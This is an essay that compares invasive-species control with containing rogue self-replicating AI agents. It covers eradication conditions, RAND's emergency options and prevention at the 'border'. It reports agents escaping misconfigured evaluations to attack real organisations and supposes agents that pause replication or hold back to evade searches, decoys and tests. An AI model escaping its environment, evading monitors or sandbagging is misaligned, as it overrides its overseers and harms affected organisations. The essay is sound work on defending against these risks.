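A strong Allee effect can make it unnecessary to find every individual. For example, a moth colony might shrink whenever it has fewer than 100 members, because too few females find mates. If the colony has 800 moths, killing 90% leaves 80 and it will probably die out, but killing 80% leaves 160 and it recovers. However, nobody knows the threshold for most pests, and in some species a single fertile pair can restart the population.

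People can create a similar effect by releasing sterile males. A wild female that mates with one leaves no offspring, and the method works especially well if females usually mate only once. Let N be the number of wild males, S the number of sterile males people release in each generation, and λ the number of surviving daughters each female would leave without the releases. If sterile males compete equally for mates, the next generation will have this many wild males:

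λN × N/(N + S)

The population shrinks if N is smaller than S/(λ − 1). Suppose there are a million wild males (N), people release nine million sterile ones each generation (S), and λ is 5. The number of wild males falls to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500 and 50, and then effectively to zero. The population falls by a larger fraction each generation because the same number of sterile males is competing with fewer wild ones. In hunting, by contrast, the last animals take the most effort to remove. If the outbreak begins with three million wild males, the same releases are too small, and the population grows.

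### The hornet and the screwworm

The northern giant hornet, an Asian species that attacks honeybee colonies, turned up in Washington State in December 2019. In October 2020, state entomologists attached radio tags to captured hornets, followed one to its nest and destroyed the nest. They destroyed three more nests in 2021. Washington had no confirmed detections in the next three years, and officials declared the species eradicated from the United States in December 2024.

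The conditions were unusually favourable. An ocean separated the hornets from their native range, and destroying a nest before the new queens left it removed a whole colony. Three years without a detection are good evidence of absence only if searchers would probably have found a surviving population. They would miss one three years in a row about 6% of the time if they had a 60% chance of finding it each year, and about half the time if they had a 20% chance. The hornets might also have died out without the campaign because there were so few.

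The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals. Releases of sterile flies eliminated it from the United States in the 1960s, and later campaigns pushed it south through Mexico and Central America. But the fly still lived in South America, so officials had to keep releasing sterile flies in Panama to stop it from returning. Cases in Panama rose sharply in 2023, and the fly reached Mexico in 2024. In June 2026, officials confirmed it in a calf in South Texas.

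At first the response seemed to work. The US Department of Agriculture reported only four new infestations in August and three in September, according to Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026). But Sonja Swiger, an entomologist at Texas A&M, attributed the lull to hot, dry weather. Total infestations rose from 79 to 130 in the first 12 days of November, according to KEDT's *New World screwworm cases rise to 130, with new cattle infestations* (2026). By the end of the month, the fly had spread across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. All but two of the 130 infestations were in domestic animals, perhaps partly because people rarely inspect wild ones.

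The main problem in late 2026 was a shortage of sterile flies. Factories in Panama and Mexico produced about 200 million a week, too few to cover the expanding outbreak. Officials shifted releases towards Arizona and New Mexico, and more cases then appeared in South Texas. A new factory in Texas, costing an estimated $600 million, should open in April 2027, but a state veterinary official told Texas Public Radio that supplies might not be adequate until late that year. The earlier eradication spared American ranchers decades of losses, but keeping the fly out depended on a barrier that people had to maintain permanently.

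### Early detection and rapid response

If an invader gets past the border, the next step is to find and remove it before it establishes a population. This is called early detection and rapid response. Someone reports an unusual plant or animal, and a specialist identifies it. A team then maps how far it has spread, restricts movement out of the area and begins treatment. The team keeps returning until it has found nothing for a set period, which is three years in California's weed programme.

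In 1999, divers found the black-striped mussel, a Caribbean species, in a 12.5-hectare marina bay in Darwin, Australia, probably within six months of its arrival. Officials quickly quarantined the bay and treated the water with bleach and copper sulphate, and the mussel disappeared. In Texas, officials responded to the screwworm within days with more traps, quarantine zones and millions of sterile flies (Vasquez 2026, *Here's what officials are doing to stop the spread*). The fast response was not enough, because there were too few sterile flies and a large screwworm population across the border.

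Statistical evidence on whether a fast response makes eradication more likely is mixed. Reaction time made no significant difference across 136 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, but it was an important factor in a later comparison of 173 campaigns. Speed probably helps mainly by keeping the infested area small, so a fast response may achieve little if the species has already spread unnoticed.

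An equivalent procedure for AI agents would begin with a report of unusual activity. Investigators would identify the model and its harness, disconnect the affected machines, and search other networks for the same files and methods. They would also cancel stolen passwords and fix the flaws the agents had used, because otherwise another copy could get in the same way.

### The return of Emotet

Criminals used the Emotet botnet to install other malicious software on well over a million computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of its servers. Infected computers then connected to police servers, which sent them an update that removed Emotet in April.

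In November 2021, computers infected with another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet. The police had found an efficient way to reach the infected machines, but some copies of the code and some people able to use it remained. In Bomford and O'Brien's terms, the campaign failed to prevent new arrivals. Bomford and O'Brien describe a similar problem in Australia, where recreational hunters are thought to have released goats into areas that others were trying to clear.

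The takedown still stopped Emotet for about ten months. Disrupting a botnet can be worthwhile even if it returns, but it is not eradication.

### Applying the conditions to AI agents

**Removal must outpace growth.** Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days. If owners removed agents as soon as they detected them, and at a steady rate, half of any group would disappear every ten days. The population would shrink only if it would otherwise take more than ten days to double. Removing some agents could also free servers for the rest, much as culling left more food for the remaining goats on Raoul Island. Searching for software doesn't have to become as expensive as searching for goats, because one program can check thousands of machines for the same files. But the last agents might be on machines whose owners never run the check, or might have changed enough to escape it. If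 the agents depend on cooperation, defenders might only have to reduce the population below an Allee threshold, the size below which it would shrink on its own.

**New agents must not arrive.** This is probably the hardest condition to meet, because a person or a scheduled program could restart the population from one stored copy of the weights. If the agents used an open model, many people would also hold copies for legitimate purposes. Preventing every new escape would be like keeping a region free of feral cats while people there kept cats as pets. Defenders might remove every running agent and have to do it again a month later, as California did with its fruit flies.

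**Every agent that can replicate must be at risk of removal.** A company can cut off all the agents that use its hosted model, if it can recognise them. But agents that run on their own copies of the weights might have no central server, so seizing servers, which worked against Emotet, might stop few of them. Some could run in countries that refuse to cooperate, or on private machines that investigators have no legal right to search. Bomford and O'Brien note that pest controllers likewise need legal access to private land.

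**People should be able to detect the last agents.** A running agent uses electricity and processing time and usually sends some network traffic, but a copy on a disconnected disk does none of these. Three years without seedlings is useful evidence that a weed has gone because many of its seeds would have sprouted or died by then. Stored weights can remain intact and unused for that long. With good enough monitoring, investigators could reasonably declare that no agents were running, but not that nobody held a copy.

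Eradication is therefore most plausible for a small group of agents on a few known networks, especially if they use a closed model whose weights have not leaked. For a widespread population that uses an open model, a more realistic aim would be to remove running agents quickly, since others are likely to appear.

### RAND's options for an emergency

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) considers a far worse case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examines three responses that a country could in principle carry out quickly and alone: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. According to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), none was reliable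 and all could do enormous damage. Vermeer told Vox that people often suggest such drastic measures as though they were viable.

Bomford and O'Brien's conditions help explain why these options could fail. An electromagnetic pulse can damage power grids and electronics over a vast area, but shielded computers and some disconnected disks might survive, so not every copy would be at risk. People would also lose hospitals, communications and much of the equipment they needed to find the remaining copies. An internet shutdown, like a fence, would stop agents from spreading between disconnected networks, but those already on a machine could keep running and spread again when the connections returned. A shutdown would help only if defenders could find and remove the agents before then, without the internet.

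Defensive AI could be more selective. It might search for rogue agents, block their access to new machines and remove them faster than human teams could. But to reach every copy, it would need access to many computers, including some whose owners had not agreed. An agent that took over the defensive system would gain the same access. Mistakes could also do serious harm, since a tool that mistook a hospital's software for a rogue agent might shut that software down. The traps set for muskrats in Britain also caught unintended targets, with seven other animals caught for every muskrat.

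A defensive program that copied itself would add a second population to control. In 2003, someone released Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm from Windows computers and tried to install the missing security fix. It spread without the owners' permission, and its traffic disrupted many of the networks it was apparently meant to protect. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004, but a defensive AI that could rewrite its own code might remove that limit.

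All of these responses also depend on identifying the attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US officials most needed to find out who or what was responsible. If they mistook a foreign government's attack for a rogue AI's, shutting down networks would do little to stop that government, and detonating a nuclear weapon overhead could start a war.

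## Prevention before arrival

Prevention means stopping an alien species before it arrives, for example by cleaning a ship's tanks or refusing a permit to import a plant. It is often cheaper than removing an established population, but it costs money every year, and most of the species it keeps out would have failed anyway. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of arrival is getting out of the environment where its developer meant it to run.

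### The economic case

Leung, Lodge and colleagues (2002), in *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure*, calculated how much it would be worth paying to keep zebra mussels, which clog water pipes, out of a lake with a power plant. Over seven years, the mussels had reached 44% of 95 at-risk lakes in Michigan, which works out at a risk of about 0.7% per lake per month. Prevention is worth buying if

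cost of prevention ≤ reduction in the chance of invasion × loss from an invasion

Cutting the monthly risk by a tenth would be worth up to $27,000 a month, or $324,000 a year. This implies that an invasion would cost nearly $40 million. By comparison, in 2001 the US Fish and Wildlife Service gave the states a total of $825,000 to deal with all aquatic invaders in all lakes.

However, most lakes have no power plant, and nobody had measured the cost of cutting the risk by a tenth. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out harm to native mussels. In a separate hypothetical example, Leung and colleagues found that a planner who looked only five years ahead should spend nothing on prevention. Even over 25 years, the best policy accepted some risk, because removing the last of it cost more than it saved.

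In *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022) added up the costs reported since 1960. They found $2.8 billion spent on prevention, $72.7 billion spent on managing species that had already arrived, and $1,131 billion in damage. On average, spending on a species began 11 years after the first reported damage.

These totals don't show that extra money should go to prevention. Spending on prevention could be low because prevention is cheap and keeps most invaders out. Cuthbert and colleagues consider this explanation but doubt that it is complete, because damage keeps rising. Also, only 24 countries reported any spending on prevention, and the records rarely show whether a measure worked.

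New Zealand spent about NZ$1.4 million dealing with a colony of red imported fire ants near Auckland airport that could have cost at least NZ$318 million a year. This is one of the best examples cited for prevention, but the ants had already arrived, so it is better evidence for acting quickly than for border controls.

Suppose 100 alien species would reach a country each year without controls, and each invasion costs $10 million. The tens rule predicts that one of the 100 would become invasive. A border programme costs $2 million a year and stops 60 of them. On average it prevents 0.6 invasions a year and saves $6 million, so it is worth the money even though about 59 of the 60 species would not have become invasive anyway.

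If a rapid-response team spends $1 million on each new invader and removes 80% of them before they do any damage, an invasion costs $3 million on average. The border programme then saves only $1.8 million a year, which is less than it costs to run. A long lag between arrival and damage would also weaken the case for prevention. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $10 million of damage in 40 years is worth about $1.4 million today. Neither calculation includes extinctions, which later spending cannot reverse.

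Spending on prevention is also riskier than spending on control of a known invader, according to the economics magazine Choices (2006). Border staff cannot always tell harmful arrivals from harmless ones, or stop all the harmful ones, so managers who dislike risk often do too little prevention.

### Controlling the route

Pathway management controls the route by which species travel, regardless of which species use it. It is most useful for stowaways, because nobody knows in advance which species a ship's tank contains. But formal risk assessments rarely cover pathways. According to slides from the International Pest Risk Research Group (IPRRG, 2017), 96% of assessments covered a single species and 4% covered several species or a pathway.

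The best evidence that prevention before arrival can work comes from the Great Lakes. In 1993, Canada and the United States began requiring ships to exchange freshwater ballast for seawater before entering the lakes, to wash out or kill freshwater animals. But *Bridging Troubled Waters* (Holeck, Mills and colleagues, 2004) reported that the apparent rate of invasion then went up.

The biologist Anthony Ricciardi explains in The Conversation's *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species* that the rule exempted ships that declared they had no ballast to pump out, which was most of the ships coming in. Their "empty" tanks held an average of 47 tonnes of water and 15 tonnes of sediment, with living animals in them. After unloading at one port, a ship would take on lake water, which mixed with what was left in the tanks, and then discharge the mixture at the next port.

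Canada closed the gap in 2006 and the United States in 2008, by requiring all ocean-going ships to flush their tanks with seawater. *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion* (Ricciardi and MacIsaac, 2022) reports that people discovered 19 new invaders between 1981 and 1993, 26 between 1994 and 2006, and only four between 2007 and 2019. Changes in water temperature, search effort and shipping did not explain the fall. Some recent arrivals may still be too scarce to notice, but they would account for the whole difference only if more than 20 species had gone undetected.

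Flushing tanks with seawater works well in the Great Lakes because the lakes are fresh. It would do much less for ships sailing between two saltwater ports. The international Ballast Water Management Convention, adopted in 2004, therefore also limits the number of living organisms in discharged ballast water. Nearly all the ships it covers have had to meet this standard since September 2024, usually by filtering the water and then treating it with ultraviolet light or chemicals. For organisms at least 0.05 mm across, the limit is ten per cubic metre. A ship discharging 10,000 cubic metres could still legally release almost 100,000 of them, so the standard lowers propagule pressure but does not end it. The Great Lakes results measure the effect of flushing, so they aren't evidence of how well this standard works.

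Wood-boring insects travel in pallets and crates. Under an international standard from 2002, exporters must treat the wood, for example by heating it to 56 °C throughout for 30 minutes, and stamp it. Haack and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the standard had cut the share of infested shipments entering the United States by 36 to 52%, to about one in a thousand. At that rate, a country receiving ten million such shipments a year would still get about 10,000 infested ones.

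Border inspectors miss many pests because they can check only a sample of what arrives. If 1% of the plants in a large shipment carry a pest, an inspector who checks 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no infested plant. To get that chance below 5%, the inspector would have to check about 300. Work and colleagues estimated in 2005 that American inspectors detected only 19 to 50% of the insect species arriving in the types of cargo studied. Inspectors in the Great Lakes have an easier job because they can measure how salty a ship's ballast water is instead of searching it for animals.

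### Banned and permitted lists

Some imports are themselves organisms, such as pets and garden plants, so a government has to decide which species to let in. It can ban the species on a list and allow the rest, or allow those on a list and refuse the rest until someone has assessed them.

Bans tend to come late because a species usually has to do some damage before anyone proposes banning it. *Python Hunting*, a 2025 law article by Stone and Stone, cites evidence that people released the first Burmese pythons in Florida's Everglades before 1985. The federal government did not ban imports until 2012.

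Australia uses a permitted list for plants. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* describes the country's screening test, which has 49 questions about a species' biology, ecology and distribution. Officials accept a plant that scores below 1, reject one that scores above 6, and investigate those in between. One economic analysis estimated that the system would save up to A$1.8 billion over 50 years.

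A permitted list can keep out many harmless species. According to *Are High-Impact Species Predictable?*, people have brought at least 1,000 tropical and subtropical grasses to Australia, of which 155 have spread into the wild and 21 do serious harm. Suppose a test rejects 90% of harmful grasses and 10% of the others. It would reject 19 of the 21 harmful grasses, but also 98 of the other 979, so about five in six rejections would be mistakes.

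Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune raised this problem in *When to ignore advice* (1999). The test would still be worth using if admitting a harmful grass cost more than about five times as much as rejecting a harmless one. That seems likely, since gardeners and farmers can usually choose another grass. But real tests may do worse than this example, because the researchers who studied the 21 harmful grasses found them harder to predict than grasses that merely spread.

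### How AI agents got out in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Meta and Google models were involved in similar cases in tests run by Irregular, an AI security company. Press Trust of India reported that in September, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

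All but the last of these incidents began in an evaluation, as did the attack on Hugging Face. Cybersecurity evaluations are an especially risky route because the agent's task is to break into computers. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, an agent may attack a real company while following its test instructions.

The models came from several developers, which is a good reason to control the route out as well as the models that seem most dangerous. Developers could block outside connections by default in every test and training environment, and have someone try to get out of each one before an agent starts work there. Contractors would need to follow the same rules. Exempting environments that a developer already believes are sealed would repeat the mistake of the 1993 ballast rule, which exempted ships reported to have no ballast on board.

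Tests may account for less of the danger than the record suggests, because developers monitor their own tests and can report what they find, whereas a thief running a stolen model would try to avoid detection.

### Border controls for AI

**Securing model weights.** A developer that keeps its weights secret can try to stop anyone, including the model itself, from copying them out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, lists 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, too many for any single barrier to block. Because the files are large, defenders can slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves the machines that store them. At one gigabyte a day, the 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade experiments would take about four months to copy. Such a limit would not stop an insider who copied the weights onto a disk, or an agent that moved only its instructions and memory.

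**Checking who rents compute.** Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities, which would make it harder for an agent to rent a server. But like the weed test, this would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a company's million customers are fronts for rogue agents, and its check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 fronts and about 10,000 legitimate customers. Mistakes would do less harm if the company asked flagged customers for more evidence instead of banning them. The check still wouldn't stop an agent from running on stolen servers or paying a person to rent a server for it.

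**Controlling reproduction.** Müller and colleagues want centralised human control over all AI reproduction. This would work like a permitted list, since no system could copy itself without approval. Boudry's ban on releasing self-replicating agents is closer to a banned list. Australia can enforce a permitted list because most plants have to enter through a limited number of ports, airports and mail centres. But any computer can copy a file, so complete control would require monitoring a huge number of machines. Controlling only large data centres would be more practical, but it would miss small models on household devices. Population pacing, the proposal to limit how many agents developers deploy, would reduce the number that could escape at once, much as ballast treatment reduces the number of organisms a ship can release.

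### Duties on owners

Stone and Stone use the Burmese python as a model for machines that keep running after their owners abandon them. They imagine a self-driving taxi that keeps earning fares and recharging itself after the company that owned it has closed, so that there might be nobody to sue, as with the pythons.

One proposal is to license makers and owners, tag every risky machine, impose criminal penalties for releasing one, and require kill switches where necessary. Owners would also pay for removal in advance. The fee would go to whoever captured an abandoned machine, or back to an owner who disposed of it properly. A regulator could check whether an owner still had control by asking them to give the machine an instruction and seeing whether it obeyed.

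The right fee would be hard to set. If owners abandoned one machine in 100 and each cost $5,000 to retrieve, a non-refundable fee of $50 per machine would cover the cost but give owners little reason to act responsibly. A refundable deposit of $5,000 would give them a much stronger reason, but many people could not afford it. Paying hunters may not be enough either. Florida pays them for each python they catch but still seems to be failing to control the snakes.

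The proposals suit robots better than software. A robot can carry a permanent tag, but an agent could omit its tag when it copied itself. A bounty on rogue agents might encourage people to start new ones to catch. Requiring companies to show that they control their agents would be more useful, because it could reveal forgotten agents before they caused trouble. Joshua Stone, who co-wrote the proposals, is general counsel to an AI security company, so he may have a commercial interest in stricter rules.

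### What open release does to a border

Publishing a model's weights deliberately introduces the model to every country at once, and nobody can reverse this. The decision to publish is therefore the last chance to keep it out. A developer or regulator could screen models before release, as Australia screens plants before import, and block any that seemed able to sustain a population without human help.

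But nobody could yet check whether such a test worked. *Applying a weed risk assessment approach to GM crops* notes that researchers can only establish a test's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happened, which is difficult for genetically modified plants because regulators have assessed so few. Gordon, Gantz and colleagues (2012), in *Weed Risk Assessment for Aquatic Plants*, could calibrate their test on species with a known history, including 39 major invaders of the continental United States. There is no confirmed case of a model founding a lasting rogue population, so researchers would have no known invaders on which to calibrate a test for AI. A model that passed could also become dangerous later, as with invasion debt.

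Refusing to release models would hinder researchers and people defending computer networks, who use open models. It would also achieve little if only one country did it. The Great Lakes rules worked after both countries on the shore had adopted them, but a model published anywhere can reach the rest of the world within hours. Once the weights are public, the remaining controls apply to the places where an agent might run. Cloud companies can still check their customers, and owners can fix flaws in their servers.

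## Where the comparison fails

Set out as an argument, the comparison between invasive species and AI agents runs as follows:

1. Some introduced species reproduce quickly, find unused resources and leave their old enemies behind.
2. These features cause them to spread explosively.
3. AI agents that copy themselves have similar features.
4. Such agents may therefore spread explosively too.

An argument from analogy needs more than a list of similarities. In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) cites this as an example of a very weak analogy. Reid did not show that any of the shared features helps to produce life. According to the philosopher Paul Bartha, a good analogy needs a clear connection between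 the shared features and the conclusion in the familiar case, and no known difference that would break that connection in the new one.

The comparison holds for the basic rule that a population grows when it adds members faster than it loses them. But this rule is arithmetic, and it would apply to AI agents without any research on invasive species. Invasion biology adds something only when it predicts more than this, such as how many founders a population needs. Those predictions depend on how organisms live, so they may fail where AI agents differ from organisms.

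### Do these features cause the spread?

Even for plants and animals, it is doubtful that leaving enemies behind causes invasions. Almost every introduced species leaves some behind, yet most never become invasive, and experiments on enemy release have given mixed results. A defender of the argument can reply that its conclusion is only that agents "may" spread, and that some other causes have better support. For example, researchers who set the number of founders in advance found that larger releases succeed more often. Relying only on causes like this would make the argument more convincing but narrower.

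Some similarities between invasive species and AI agents are reasons to doubt that agents will spread explosively. Both tend to attract attention as they become common, which makes explosive spread harder. Similarly, Mars is freezing, like the Antarctic lakes where microbes live, but the cold makes life on Mars less likely.

### Differences that hide the danger

**Shared plans and discoveries.** Copies of an AI agent can work towards one aim and tell one another what they have learned, whereas cane toads spread across Australia without a plan. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* claims that such sharing is impossible in nature, which is too strong, because bacteria share resistance genes. But a gene passes between individual cells, while one message can reach every agent at once.

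In Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents that divide up a search do useful work in proportion to their number. If they could also reuse each other's discoveries, the work might grow with the square of their number. That would double the collaboration gain and greatly reduce the group size needed for growth.

Sharing may work much less well in practice. Crawley and Tanaka cite tests by Zhan and colleagues in which success at reproducing software rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. On that pattern, going from 512 agents to 1,024 helps no more than going from one to two. Defenders could also find and block a shared channel, and mistakes can spread through it as quickly as discoveries.

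Boudry doubts that AI systems have the kind of goals a plan would need. He argues that animals have lasting drives tied to self-preservation, while an AI system has narrow targets that depend on its task. He also cites Eric Drexler, who points out that one AI system may consist of dozens of models started for brief jobs, with no lasting entity behind them. These arguments are reasons not to assume that agents will want to survive. But agents can follow a plan without that drive, because a person could instruct them to keep copies of themselves running.

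**Sudden improvement.** The cane toad's advance took 80 years to quadruple in speed. HUN-REN notes that AI agents could improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. They could also install a newly released model. Suppose 1,000 agents are increasing by 1% a day. At that rate, there would be about 1,350 after 30 days. If a new model immediately raised the rate to 10% a day, there would be about 17,400, and no one could have predicted the change from the earlier counts.

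However, the new model might need better processors than the agents' servers have, or it might refuse to continue the old model's task. Defenders could also use the new model.

An agent may know investigators' methods before a search begins, whereas the last goats on Raoul Island learned to avoid hunters only after the hunt had begun. The agent could stop copying itself during a search and resume afterwards. However, it would not know from general knowledge which machines a particular team was watching, and if it stopped copying itself for too long, it could not replace the copies it lost.

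### A population that stops growing on purpose

A hypothetical population of agents starts with one member and doubles every day. After eight days it has 256 members, all of which follow an instruction to stop there. They replace lost copies but add no others. Investigators discover the population a month later, count it every day for two months, and find about 256 members each time.

The agents could resume doubling at any time and would pass a million 12 days later, but someone who had only these counts would probably conclude that the invasion had failed to spread. A logistic growth curve fitted to them would put the habitat's limit at about 256 agents. In Crawley and Tanaka's equation, a constant population means that additions only just replace losses, which would suggest that the agents could barely sustain themselves.

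These models estimate what a population can do from its current behaviour. That is usually reasonable for animals. Natural selection favours rabbits that breed when they have food and space, so a rabbit population that has stopped growing has probably run into a limit. Some bacteria delay their attack on a host until they are numerous, but they keep multiplying in the meantime.

A worm simulated in *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) is a partial precedent. Each infected machine stopped searching for targets once it had infected a fixed number of others. With a limit of two, the worm spread more slowly but still reached most vulnerable machines within 17 hours, and the resulting botnet was more robust against the detection method being tested. Unlike the imaginary agents, however, this worm kept growing until it ran short of targets.

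Restraint would be hard to maintain if the agents varied. If one of the 256 lost the instruction to stop replicating, its descendants could outnumber the rest in eight days. A long pause is therefore more plausible if the agents are exact copies or if they remove any that break the rule.

Investigators would need experiments to tell whether agents were holding back or failing to spread. They could add suitable decoy servers and see whether the population grew. If it did, a shortage of servers had probably been limiting it. If it did not, the agents might be holding back, or they might have recognised the decoys. Investigators could also run a captured copy in a sealed network to see how well it replicated, although an agent that recognised the test might hold back there too.

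### Differences that exaggerate the danger

**People control the habitat.** The owner of a server can often switch it off and restore last month's version, which nobody can do with a forest. If owners wiped and rebuilt their machines every 30 days on average, a typical copy would last no more than 30 days, and the population would shrink unless each copy set up more than one successor in that time. This protection is weakest on neglected devices, and a rebuilt machine may still have the flaw that let the agent in. Some owners, such as hospitals, can't switch off their machines without causing harm.

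**One fix can protect many machines.** A software company can send the same fix to millions of computers, whereas conservationists cannot make a whole forest resistant to an ant. The fix has to arrive in time. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* estimates the time a well-designed worm needs to reach a large share of its targets as

(ln N)/β

Defenders have about ln(N)/β hours to fix most of the machines before doing so becomes practically useless, where N is the number of vulnerable machines and β is the worm's maximum infection rate per hour. For a worm like Code Red, with about 360,000 vulnerable machines and 1.8 infections per hour, that is about seven hours. Agents whose numbers doubled every 29 hours would give defenders far longer, about 22 days. But a fix blocks only one way in, and the worm that Guan and colleagues built could look for others.

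**Agents have no long history in the wild.** Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", a reference to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the virus came from a lineage that natural selection had shaped over hundreds of millions of years to spread between hosts, while people have always controlled how AI develops. Müller and colleagues later said they had meant the comparison to argue for precaution and regulation.

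Boudry's point also applies to invasive species, whose ancestors survived in the wild long before people moved them. Early rogue agents have no such history, which is a good reason to expect them to fail often. But training can supply skills without a history of survival, and the agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 had no such history.

### Differences that cut both ways

**Copies share weaknesses.** The WannaCry worm encrypted files on Windows computers in 2017 and demanded payment. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) explains that the worm first checked whether a particular web address was active and stopped if it was. A security researcher registered the address, which halted copies around the world, though altered versions followed.

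If exact copies all respond alike, a defence with a 60% chance of working stops either all of them or none, much as one flaw can expose every machine that runs the same software. But defenders who capture a copy can test many defences on it before choosing one.

**Defenders can use similar AI.** Defenders can run the same model as the agents they are pursuing, whereas people on Guam could not use brown tree snakes to hunt other brown tree snakes. Defenders may also have better models, since developers keep the weights of some of their strongest systems secret. But defenders have to close every route into a network without disrupting legitimate software, while an attacker needs only one. Better AI could help either side more, depending on who gets it first and whether finding flaws becomes easier than fixing them.

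**An individual is hard to define.** Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its subagents as one unit if they act as one system. Copying a file or restarting a program adds to the population only if it produces another active system that can help add more. Even then, the count can be unclear. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, copies on weak machines relied on models running on powerful machines. Counting infected machines would make that population look sturdier than counting working models would.

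Ecologists have a similar problem counting aspen trees, because a whole stand may be one plant joined at the roots. They can count stems and genetic individuals separately, and investigators could likewise report separate counts of machines, models and independent agents. A single total could exaggerate the danger by counting one system's subagents as thousands of rogue agents, or understate it by leaving out stored copies.

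### Rival models

Biological invasions are only one possible model for rogue agents. Boudry considers computer viruses the closest. Others make better predictions about particular questions.

| Model | What it predicts better | What it misses in AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computer worms | Speed of spread through a known flaw | Ability to find new flaws and choose targets |
| Botnets | Effect of seizing the servers that issue commands | Populations with no central command |
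| Epidemics | Share of machines that people must protect | Ability to enter a protected machine another way |
| Organised crime | Reactions to police, money and informants | Fast copying, and no fear of prison |
| Biological invasions | Failed releases, long delays and recovery after removal | Shared plans and deliberate restraint |

Worm models are useful because they relate a worm's speed to the rate at which infected machines try new addresses, which defenders can limit. In the model in *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016), halving that rate doubles the time the worm needs to reach any given share of its targets. Limiting the rate would help less against an agent that already had a list of good targets.

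Epidemic models add immunity. *Worm Epidemics in Wireless Adhoc Networks* (2007) divides machines into vulnerable, infected and immune, and a machine becomes immune to a worm when its owner fixes the flaw the worm uses. If each infected machine would infect three others before someone repaired it, fixing more than two thirds of all machines in advance would make an outbreak shrink. Invasion biology has no equally simple target, but the epidemic calculation fails if an agent can get into "immune" machines through a different flaw.

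Organised crime is a better model for opponents that follow the news and react to it. In October 2013, the FBI closed Silk Road, an online drug market, and a successor opened about a month later. Rogue agents might also move, hide money or pay people to help them. But police can persuade a gang member to inform on the others by offering a shorter prison sentence, and that offer would mean nothing to an agent. A gang also needs time to find and train recruits, while an agent in the four-country experiment set up a new copy in under an hour.

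Several models can strengthen a conclusion only if they support it for different reasons. The basic worm model uses the same equation as a simple epidemic model, so it adds little evidence that spread slows as targets run out. Organised crime and biological invasions have less in common, yet both suggest that a population can return after removal if the conditions that supported it remain.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

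Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* distinguishes predictive analogies, which support claims about a new case, from conceptual ones, which can suggest what to investigate. The philosopher John Norton argues that each analogy depends on particular facts about the case, and Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal rule separates good predictions from bad ones.

To infer from bird releases that small groups of AI agents usually fail, a researcher would have to show that the birds and the agents fail for similar reasons. If agents fail because they all share one software fault, the bird records are little help in predicting what will happen once someone fixes it. Galileo, by contrast, could infer that the Moon has mountains because light and shadow behave alike there and on Earth. He saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and knew that mountain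 peaks on Earth catch the light in the same way.

An analogy can also lose its support when researchers learn more. Physicists once used fluid flow as a model for heat. The philosopher Mary Hesse argued that this analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved. AI agents could deliberately limit their own growth, which is a comparable problem for any claim that a rogue population is harmless because it has stopped growing.

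Even a good analogy usually makes a hypothesis worth testing but doesn't confirm it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an analogy mostly rearranges known facts, so it doesn't add evidence as a new observation would. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He thought lightning would probably also be attracted to pointed metal, but he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." For AI agents, the equivalent experiment would be ecological red teaming, in which defenders try to remove the agents as the group grows.

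A misleading analogy can also shape which data people collect. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light they gave off for patterns like musical harmonics, but quantum theory later explained that light differently. Investigators who recorded AI incidents the way ecologists record species might note where running copies appeared and how many there were, but could easily leave out stored weights, shared instructions and signs that the agents were waiting.
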